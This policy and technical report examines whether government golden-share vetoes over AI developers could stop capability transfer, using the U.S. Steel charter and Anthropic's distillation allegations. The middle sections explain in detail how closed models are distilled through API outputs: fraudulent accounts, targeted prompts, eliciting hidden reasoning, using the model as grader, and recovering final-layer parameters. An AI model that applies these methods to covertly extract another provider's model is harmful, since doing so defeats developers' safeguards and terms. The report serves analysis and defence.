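# Copying an AI model from its outputs, and what it means for government vetoes based on ownership

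## Special shares, veto triggers and what a model consists of

A special share, also called a golden share, gives a government vetoes over listed decisions of a company, regardless of how much of the company it owns. Governments have used such shares mainly to keep some control over defence firms and other strategic businesses, and some people now propose government stakes in AI developers. However, a rival can acquire part of an AI developer's ability without buying the company or any of its assets, a weakness that an arms factory mostly lacks. The rival can do this through distillation, which means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

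On 27 April 2026, China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the American company Meta from acquiring Manus, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. The $2 billion deal had already closed in December 2025, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026), so the agency was ordering the two companies to undo a finished purchase. They complied, and eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* describes the startup's return to independence. A determined state can evidently stop the sale of an AI developer, even after the deal has closed.

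Two months before that order, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude in order to improve their own models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. The figures come from Anthropic, which is an interested party. If one of the three had tried to buy Anthropic, US officials could have reviewed the purchase and the president could have blocked it. But if the allegation is right, the three gained whatever ability they did through the channel that ordinary customers use, so there was no purchase of the company to review.

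China acted against Meta under its statutory rules on foreign investment. A special share gives a government a similar power inside the company.

### How a special share works

Special shares usually date from a privatisation, in which a government sells a company to private investors but keeps one share with unusual rights because it still cares about a few of the company's decisions. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, give as examples the British government's share in BAE Systems and the French government's share in Thales, both defence companies. They add that such shares are rare in the United States.

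An ordinary shareholder has votes in proportion to the shares it owns, so a larger owner can outvote it. The holder of a special share can veto particular decisions, because the company's founding document (its charter or articles) lists things the company may not do without the holder's written consent. The directors decide everything else as they would in any other company.

The holder can therefore use the veto only after a veto trigger, meaning that an event on the list has happened or the company has proposed it. One reason is that a veto is only a power to refuse, so there must be something to refuse. The other is that private investors can price ten known restrictions much more easily than a power to object to anything, which would amount to government control of the company without the cost of buying it.

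The clearest recent example is the U.S. government's special share in United States Steel Corporation. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement with the government, and U.S. Steel issued the special share as part of that agreement. According to Friedman and colleagues, the share carries no dividends or ordinary votes, and the government cannot transfer it. The share gives the government the vetoes and the right to appoint one director.

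The vetoes stand in the company's charter, which The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* identifies as the Fifth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the list in full. Without consent, U.S. Steel may not:

- amend or waive any part of the charter, apart from changes that the security agreement itself foresees;
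- change its name, move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or move its legal domicile out of the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the capital investments it has promised;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, with exceptions for temporary idling and for events beyond its control;
- depart from the recommendations of the Treasury and Commerce departments on trade actions;
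- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or with its suppliers;
- let its average spot price over any six months fall below 85% of a published index for the same product;
- take direct financial assistance from the Japanese government, with exceptions for loans on commercial terms and for research in Japan;
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
- make material changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel in the United States, unless it intends the changes to benefit the company, its operations or its customers.

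Friedman and colleagues also mention a veto over moving production or jobs abroad in their summary of the share. The charter does not list this veto separately, although its restriction on closing plants partly overlaps with it.

Spotlight PA (2025), a Pennsylvania newsroom, quoted the unusual provision that gives the power to consent to Donald Trump or his designee while Trump is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. In the *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), dated 20 November, Trump delegated the authority to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Trump also refers to a sixth version of the charter, so the list above is best read as the terms of June 2025.

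An act taken without consent is "null and void ab initio", meaning it never had legal effect. This is stronger than a fine because, if U.S. Steel sold a plant in breach of the charter, the government could argue that no sale had taken place.

The government soon used this power. In September 2025, U.S. Steel was planning to shut down the Granite City plant, and Trump used the share's authority to halt the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Paoli (2025) in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*. The case was unusually clear because the charter named the plant and gave a date, and the company planned to shut the plant before then.

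Two features of the list matter for AI. The first is that every item restricts U.S. Steel. The words "The Corporation shall not" introduce the whole list, and each item describes something the company does or, in the case of trade recommendations, fails to do. If a competitor worked out U.S. Steel's production methods by studying steel it had bought, or hired away its metallurgists, no item on the list would apply.

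The second feature, by contrast, is that special shares can cover everyday business as well as rare events such as mergers. The items on prices and salaries do this, and the one on prices has a numerical threshold. So the device itself does not prevent a government from asking for a veto over the terms on which a company sells its product, as the government did in the case of U.S. Steel.

### Whether any government holds such a share in an AI developer

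As of December 2026, the US government appears to hold no special share in a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models. Discussion has mostly concerned ordinary ownership. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in early July that OpenAI had proposed a government stake in itself, under a plan in which other AI developers would hand over similar stakes. The talks were very preliminary. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported a few days later that Anthropic had held no such talks. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) made the comparison with U.S. Steel and said it was unclear whether officials would seek similar vetoes over AI companies.

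By November, nothing appeared to have moved beyond the proposal stage. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) discussed the OpenAI offer alongside a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. The bill would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, including chip manufacturers, and use the proceeds for annual payments to every American.

Some people in this debate use the term "golden share" loosely. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, a think tank's case against government ownership, applies it to any partial equity stake. A government with an ordinary stake of, say, 5 percent would receive 5 percent of any dividends and could lose every vote, whereas a special share might pay it nothing and still let it stop a merger by itself. OpenAI's proposal, as Axios described it, aimed to give the public part of the financial gains from AI. The proposal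 could lead to vetoes, but a stake would not automatically include them.

The evidence on China is less clear. Techdirt mentions a "supposed" Chinese government golden share in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and adds that TikTok has suggested the share covers only the subsidiary behind Douyin, the Chinese version of the app. ByteDance also trains large AI models. If the share exists and extends to that work, then one government does hold something of this kind, but Techdirt's report doesn't establish either point.

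### What a developer has that could pass to someone else

A veto over "selling the model" is ambiguous because a developer has at least five things that another party might want, and they are transferred in different ways.

| What the developer has | What it consists of | What a recipient can do with it | Who ordinarily receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Ownership of the company, with votes | Choose the directors and so, with enough shares, decide everything else | Investors |
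| Weights | The learned numbers that make up a model | Run, alter and copy the model without the developer's help | Nobody outside, or a few hosting partners, unless the developer publishes them |
| Code | The programs that train and run the model | Build or run similar models, given data and computing power | Staff |
| Staff knowledge | What engineers have learned about which methods work | Repeat the work elsewhere and skip the failed experiments | A new employer, when someone changes jobs |
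| Outputs | The text, program code or images that the model produces | Read them, use them, store them and, as a technical matter, train another model on them | Every customer, every day |

The weights are the nearest thing to the model itself. They are the numbers, billions of them or more, that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. They are stored as files, and anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model. Most leading developers therefore guard their weights closely, though some publish them for anyone to download. A veto over disposing of weights protects little once they have been published.

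Customers normally use a model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send text to the developer's computers over the internet. Those computers run the text through the model's weights and send back a reply, and the customer pays for the amount of text processed. Customers never receive the weights, no matter how many requests they make, but they can save every reply as plain text.

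How much someone can learn about a model from its replies depends partly on what the developer includes in them. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Developers often hide or encrypt these traces, so a customer sees only the answer and perhaps a summary of the steps.

Of the five things in the table, only the shares leave their previous owner when they move, and a register records the change. The other four can be in two places at once. If a thief copies the weights, the developer still has them and its service runs as before. People who pass on knowledge also keep it, which makes it hard to return. In the Manus case, eWeek cites reports that Meta had built the startup's technology into products including Instagram before the separation, and that some Manus employees had access to Meta's offices in Singapore. The companies could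 reverse the change of ownership and delete data, but Meta's engineers presumably kept whatever they had learned by then.

### An illustrative veto clause

There is no known special share in a frontier developer whose terms can be examined, so the following clause is a hypothetical example written for this report. It borrows its form from the U.S. Steel charter and covers the events that a government worried about losing an AI developer would probably think of first.

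> **Illustrative clause (constructed for this text)**
>
> The Company shall not, directly or indirectly, without the prior written consent of the holder of the Special Share:
>
> (1) register or give effect to a transfer of shares that would give any person, or persons acting together, control of the Company;
>
> (2) sell or otherwise dispose of the weights of any Model, including by supplying a copy of them to another person;
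>
> (3) grant any person an exclusive licence to use a Model, or a licence to use it without limit; or
>
> (4) merge with another company, or move its headquarters or legal domicile abroad.
>
> "Model" means an AI model that the Company has trained. Any act in breach of this clause is void.

The first limb refers to registering a transfer because shareholders sell the shares and the company records the new owner. A clause that restricts only the company therefore has to apply at registration.

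The second limb replaces U.S. Steel's plants with the weights. It also covers supplying a copy because a developer, unlike the owner of a steel mill, could hand over its weights and still keep them. Without that wording, a company might argue that supplying a copy did not dispose of the weights.

The third limb covers licensing deals that transfer most of the value of a developer's shares and weights even though the developer keeps both. A developer could do this by licensing a model exclusively to one buyer, or by letting a licensee use it permanently, for any purpose and in any quantity. The limb excludes ordinary API customers, whose right to use the model is neither exclusive nor unlimited, because a large developer has too many of them for a government to approve each one.

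The fourth limb takes the item on headquarters and domicile from the U.S. Steel charter and adds a bar on mergers. Outputs do not appear in any of the four limbs. The U.S. Steel terms, which the specimen follows here too, set a minimum price for the company's steel but do not restrict what customers do with it afterwards.

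## How a model is copied from its outputs

A rival can gain ability by training its own model on the outputs that the illustrative clause leaves out. Leading developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models for customers, as Anthropic acknowledges in the same post in which it accuses its rivals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses the word "attack" only for covert, large-scale distillation without the original developer's authorisation. Such attacks differ from routine distillation in permission and access, but the training is the same.

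### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text.

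*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and standard form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. Hinton and colleagues started from the observation that a trained model's probabilities contain much more information than its best guess. A model that recognises a picture of a BMW may give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Ordinary training data contain only the label "BMW", so a new model would need many more pictures to learn that cars resemble trucks more than vegetables. They instead trained a small model to reproduce all the large model's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

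The conversion from logits to probabilities is

> qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising T flattens the probabilities. This helps when the teacher is almost certain of its answer, because the informative differences then lie between probabilities such as one in a million and one in a billion, which are too small to affect the training. At a higher temperature they become large enough to matter. Both models use the same high temperature during training, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards.

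The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is

> Loss = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at temperature T. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. It is zero when they match exactly and positive otherwise. (Hinton and colleagues write the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher, so the student learns the same thing.) The factor T² is there because a high temperature shrinks the adjustments to the student by roughly that factor. If the correct answers are available, a second term with a lower weight can push the student towards those too.

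Suppose that both models have read "The patient has a fever and a", that T is 1, and that only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.236 |
| rash | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| headache | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.085 |

The divergence is about 0.085 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The student's probability is 0.2 too low for "cough" and 0.1 too high for each of the other tokens. Training therefore adjusts the student's weights to raise the logit of "cough" and lower each of the other two by half as much. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities would flatten to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the loss, including the factor of 4, would be about 0.098.

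An experiment on handwritten digits shows how much a student model can learn from these probabilities. Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training set. The student was biased against answering "3", but once they had corrected that bias, a single number in the network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits. So a student can learn to recognise one thing from a teacher's outputs about others, at least when those outputs include the probabilities.

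### When the API returns only text

Early APIs often returned token probabilities, but many providers have since restricted them (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). A customer of such a provider sees the word "cough" but not its probability of 0.7. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu et al., 2025) calls this the black-box setting and points out that the usual loss can't be computed in it, because the formula needs p.

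The copier can still treat whatever the teacher wrote as the right answer. If the teacher wrote "cough", the target is 1 for "cough" and 0 for the rest, and training pushes the three logits by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. If the teacher wrote "headache", the pushes are −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8, which are mostly in the wrong direction. But the teacher writes "cough" seven times out of ten, and over many samples the pushes average out to +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the same as training on the full probabilities would give. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, makes the general point that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities.

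Sampling gives only a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities. To measure the teacher's 0.1 probability for "headache" to within about 0.01, a copier would need some 900 samples at that one position, whereas an API that returned probabilities would give the number at once. Real vocabularies also have tens of thousands of tokens, and each sample shows only one of them.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out how to do this with whole answers in machine translation. Ideally, the student would match the probability the teacher gives to every possible translation of a sentence, but with their 50,000-word vocabulary for English and German, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words. They replaced all of these with the single translation the teacher rated highest, or the best one a search could find. They trained a teacher, ran it over every sentence in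 the training set, and trained the student on the resulting translations in the ordinary way.

On average, that one translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German-English and 2.3% for Thai-English. Kim and Rush wrote that the shortcut "seems like a poor approximation", but it did at least about as well as matching the teacher word by word.

For chat models, the same recipe is called supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and *SODA* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to distil closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Text has two practical advantages for a copier. Any student model can be trained on plain text, whereas probabilities are hard to compare between models from different developers, because those models usually divide text into tokens differently. The copier can also collect the answers first and train later, so closing its account after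 it has saved them doesn't stop the training.

### Four uses of a teacher

Anthropic alleges that copiers ran campaigns that used Claude in four ways, only one of which was simply collecting its answers.

Even that takes some planning, because an answer mainly shows ability at whatever the question was about. The copier needs many good questions, concentrated on the abilities it wants. One example from Anthropic is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. Any customer might send this prompt once, but in the alleged campaigns, variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times. Libon and colleagues treat the supply of prompts as a separate limit from the number of requests, since good prompts are expensive to produce at scale, and a copier with money left over can always repeat a question.

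Copiers also want reasoning traces. If the reply to a maths problem is just "42", the student can imitate the number but isn't shown how to reach it. A worked solution gives it hundreds of tokens to imitate, each showing what to do next. When Jiang (2026) stripped the reasoning from a teacher's answers in *DistillGuard*, the student became much worse at maths but no worse at writing code, presumably because a program already shows most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic has said that distillers want the reasoning more than the final answers, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language report by 许 (2026).

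When a developer shows only summaries of a model's reasoning traces, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some models, a copier can ask the model for new reasoning instead. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reasoning may differ from the hidden trace, but the difference hardly matters because the copier only needs steps that lead to good answers.

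A teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, receives a score (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. No automatic check exists for essays or open-ended advice, so a grader has to supply the scores. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics (lists of criteria), which made Claude the source of the reward. A mark from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits of information, however long the answer is. But because the mark evaluates the student's own work, it can be more useful than another example answer from the teacher, as the next part explains.

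Finally, the teacher can write tasks for the student to train on. Reinforcement learning uses up tasks quickly, and Anthropic reports that copiers seek to generate tens of thousands of unique ones. If a coding task comes with tests, for example, the student can practise on it and the tests can score each attempt without further help from the teacher.

It is debatable whether this last use counts as distillation. The student trains on the teacher's outputs, but it never imitates an answer, and much of what it learns comes from its own practice. A rule against training on a model's answers might not cover either the grading or the task-writing, although both could transfer real ability to the student.

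### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on a teacher model's answers learns to continue text that the teacher wrote. When it writes its own answers, it makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and then has to continue from text unlike its training data. If each token carried a 1% chance of such a mistake, about 95% of 300-token answers would contain at least one. Thinking Machines compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions in which a beginner ends up.

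Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, addressed the problem by training the student on text it generates itself. The student generates an answer to a prompt, and the teacher computes probabilities for the next token at each position in that answer. The student is then trained to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the current version of the student, including its mistakes.

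Thinking Machines uses a simple version in which the reward for each token the student writes is ln p − ln q. In the example of the patient with a fever, the reward would be +0.34 for "cough", −0.41 for "rash" and −0.69 for "headache". Weighted by how often the student writes each word, the average reward is about −0.092. With the sign reversed, this is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but weighted by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. It differs slightly from the 0.085 above because the divergence isn't symmetric.

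Unlike an ordinary grade, the feedback shows where an answer went wrong. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem, and the words that began this approach received the heaviest penalties. Its final answer was wrong but received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the words before it.

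In this form, the method needs a teacher that returns probabilities for text the student has written. Anyone who holds a model's weights can get these probabilities, so the method suits a developer distilling its own model or one whose weights are published. Customers of a closed model usually can't get them, but several groups have found substitutes that need only text.

Chi and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained a third model, a discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator's score is the student's reward, so the student is trained to produce answers that are harder to distinguish from the teacher's. The discriminator keeps training alongside the student. The researchers first used ordinary fine-tuning to train the student on the teacher's answers, because otherwise the discriminator could separate the two too easily. They used GPT-5-Chat as the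 teacher and collected its answers to 200,000 prompts. The method doesn't require the teacher to process any of the student's output.

In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher involved throughout. For each prompt, they collected four answers from the teacher and eight attempts from the student. The teacher compared the two groups and wrote four to twelve weighted criteria aimed at what the student's attempts lacked. It then checked each attempt against every criterion, with the attempt's source hidden. The reward for an attempt is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

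One of their problems was to find a whole number n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. No such number exists, because the expression is always odd and 2024 is even. A coherent attempt that missed the general argument met criteria worth 17 of 22 points (0.77). Another, with a made-up derivation and a guess of 337, met criteria worth 5 points (0.23). When a grader gave each attempt an overall score instead, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists another variant in which the teacher does give scores in words.

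In a matched comparison on competition maths, Hong and colleagues' text-only method beat the version that uses the teacher's probabilities. The comparison covered only one pair of related models, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But even without the probabilities, a copier can evidently do more than imitate finished answers.

### Why distillation is not weight theft

Unlike the theft of weights, distillation copies none of the teacher's files. In Kim and Rush's formulas, the teacher's parameters stay fixed while training changes the student's, and the same is true of every method above. The copier starts with a model it already has and ends with new weights for that model. The result is a derived model, meaning one that has its own weights and was trained in whole or part on another model's outputs.

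The two sets of weights need not be the same size. In the digit experiment, the teacher had two layers of 1,200 units and the student had two layers of 800, or roughly 2.4 million weights against 1.3 million. No weight in the student corresponds to any particular weight in the teacher. Hinton and colleagues thought that people had been slow to explore distillation because they equated a model's knowledge with its parameter values. The researchers proposed treating that knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, which very different sets of weights can produce.

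For the copier, distillation is worse than theft in some ways. A thief gets everything the model can do, including things nobody has thought to ask it, while a distiller has to pay for training and gets only an approximation, mostly of what its prompts covered. The distiller also needs a student model that is already competent. Agarwal and colleagues assume a student that can already write adequate text, and Thinking Machines considers it very difficult to distil what a model learns in pre-training, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. But a distiller needs only an account, whereas a thief has to get into closely guarded computers.

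A third way of copying, between these two, uses queries that can work out a model's parameters from its replies. For example, a simple model might turn d inputs into one probability using d weights and a constant. Each probability it returns gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that such methods worked against commercial prediction services.

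Modern language models are far too large and complicated for anyone to solve in this way, but in 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of some OpenAI models, though none of the layers beneath it. The last layer expands a fairly short list of internal numbers into logits for a much larger vocabulary. This leaves a regularity in the logits, which they used to reconstruct the layer. Libon and colleagues cite this work as the reason many providers restricted access to token probabilities. The restriction is a much better defence against parameter recovery, which depends on precise numbers, than against distillation, which can work from text alone.

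## How much capability the outputs carry

Distillation can work from text alone, but this leaves open how much of the teacher's ability the student gains. People often say that a model's capabilities "can be reproduced" from its outputs, which could mean three things. Suppose a copier trains a student on a teacher's answers to maths problems. The student might match the teacher at maths, which the copier sampled, at programming as well, which the copier never asked about, or at everything the teacher can do. The evidence that students can match their teachers is strong for sampled tasks, at least where the teacher shows its reasoning, and mixed for tasks outside the sample. There is little sign so far of a student matching a much stronger teacher at everything.

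### Early imitations of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by training imitation models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data. Their broad dataset consisted of conversations that people had already posted online, so they didn't need an API account to collect it.

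Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, an imitation gave a tidy, confident answer that was completely wrong.

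The results were much better when the researchers concentrated on one task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on a benchmark called Natural Questions. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 on that benchmark and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the targeted questions raised the model's score to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap, whereas training on the broad conversations lowered it to 15. Six thousand answers can't contain most of the facts needed for the benchmark, so the training probably taught the model to recall facts it already had. Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning in general the same way, and they concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of imitation.

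That was a reasonable conclusion about the models and data of 2023. The researchers also acknowledged that they had tried only plain imitation of answers, which they collected in simple ways.

### What reasoning traces changed

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, reported much more favourable results. DeepSeek generated about 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. For comparison, it trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

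| Benchmark | R1 (teacher) | 32B student of R1 | Same base, reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

On every benchmark, the student beat the model that had learned by its own practice, and on AIME it won by 25.6 points. The student has about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion parameters, although R1 uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The student still trailed R1 by about 9 points in science and programming.

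These results mostly cover a sample of tasks in maths, code and science, because R1's own reasoning training concentrated on those subjects. The gains can be uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But GPT-4o scored far higher in science (49.9% to 33.8%) and programming (32.9% to 16.9%), so the maths score alone would badly overstate the student's ability.

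DeepSeek was also distilling its own model, so it had complete reasoning traces, which closed developers often hide. A copier working through an API would usually get less from each request, but it could make many more requests. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleges are 20 times the size of DeepSeek's dataset.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that even a thousand examples can be enough. They sent 59,029 questions to a Gemini reasoning model and saved its reasoning traces and answers. To select 1,000 examples, they removed questions that Qwen models could already answer, then chose from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

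The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, while Gemini scored 60.0%. The researchers then raised the student's score to 56.7% with a method that didn't involve the teacher: they added the word "Wait" when the student was about to stop reasoning. The test has only 30 problems, so these scores represent 8, 15, 18 and 17 correct answers, and the one-problem difference between Gemini and the student's final score means little. But the student's rise from 8 to 15 came with gains on two larger benchmarks.

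Only 53.6% of the thousand answers were correct. The student improved anyway, which suggests that it was mainly learning how to work through a problem, using maths it had already seen in pre-training. This would also explain why training on all 59,000 examples added little. However, training on a thousand examples chosen at random gave much worse results, and the researchers used the length of Gemini's traces to choose theirs. The method therefore needs closer to 59,000 requests than 1,000.

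Training on outputs from more recent closed models also works. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the model solved 0.76% of problems before training and 3.43% after training on questions with final answers only. With the traces, it solved between 52% and 55%. The traces helped much less on the harder MATH benchmark, where the model solved 11% with final answers only and between 12% and 16% with the traces. Training on summaries of the traces also helped, but less than training on the full traces.

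*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that distillation from reasoning traces improved student models on most of 15 reasoning tasks, but had little effect or did harm on four or five, including some logic puzzles.

### Tasks the copier did not sample

To find out whether a student has learned an ability or memorised answers, researchers have to test it on tasks it didn't train on. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) did this for judgments about how to proceed in long software tasks. The student's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 92.9% on the questions used for training, and from 42.7% to 62.4% on questions from tasks it had never seen. The comparison isn't exact, because the second pair of figures averages results from two orderings of the answer options. The gain of about 20 points on new tasks is real learning, but it is less than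 half the gain on the training questions.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) found a similar proportion with very little data. After training on 37 examples of its teacher's work, a student with 8 billion parameters attempted 44 tasks of a different kind. The teacher solved 20, and the student solved about half as many, with 9 in one round and 11 in another. The student may have had some of that ability before the distillation.

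Training methods that score the student's own attempts also improve its performance on new tasks. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students consulted a closed teacher through text during training and then worked alone. A student with 9 billion parameters gained 9.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, two software benchmarks outside its training. Removing the distillation step but keeping the consultation lowered performance in the training environment from 59.8 to 47.5, so the teacher's advice alone did not account for the full result. *ActionOPD* (2026) also reports gains on three agent benchmarks excluded from training, and larger gains from the stronger of two teachers, even when teacher and student came from different model families.

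In all four studies, though, the new tasks resembled the old ones, so we can infer little from them about how training on one capability affects unrelated ones. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ReAD*. They distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one, spending the whole training budget on one of eight capabilities at a time, such as maths, code, tool use or work in several languages. They then tested the smaller model on all eight.

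With 150 million training tokens, the targeted capability gained an average of 4.79 points out of 100, while the others lost an average of 1.57. The capabilities that improved most gained more between 20 and 80 million tokens than between 80 and 150 million. The losses in other capabilities grew with the number of tokens. A schedule that moved tokens between capabilities during training cut the average loss to 0.38 without reducing the gain. A copier can therefore avoid most of the damage, but it shouldn't expect maths data to improve its model's other capabilities too.

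Knowledge may be harder to transfer than skill. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used artificial tasks in which researchers could give the teacher extra facts and extra skills separately, and found that the student learned the skills but not the facts. The question is not settled, since the paper also cites a study in which students did acquire facts through a related method. Some researchers doubt that the skills are new, and argue that distillation mostly makes a student better at finding answers it could already produce occasionally.

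That kind of improvement is still valuable to a copier, because a model that finds the right answer on the first attempt is much more useful than one that finds it once in 64 attempts. But if distillation mainly draws out what the student has already learned, it can't make up for a weak student.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

To match a teacher in general, a copier would have to sample nearly everything the teacher can do. Gudibande and colleagues thought this would take a dataset much closer in size to the pre-training dataset, which was about a thousand times larger than their own. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied distillation on something like that scale. They trained students from scratch to match a teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion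 tokens.

They measured each model by its cross-entropy on new text, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. They found that the student's loss follows the formula

> L_S = L_T + m × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The multiplier m is

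> m = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

where L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training with the same size and data. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

The second term of the first formula is the part of the teacher's performance that the student fails to pick up. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, and with unlimited amounts of both the student would equal its teacher. In a few runs the student did better than its teacher, which the formula doesn't allow for. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss.

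A better teacher has a lower L_T, which helps the student directly. But m rises as L_T falls, because a better teacher is harder for the student to mimic. If improving the teacher lowers L_T by 0.10 and raises m by 0.12, the student ends up 0.02 worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Because of it, a copier with a small student doesn't always gain by choosing the strongest teacher available.

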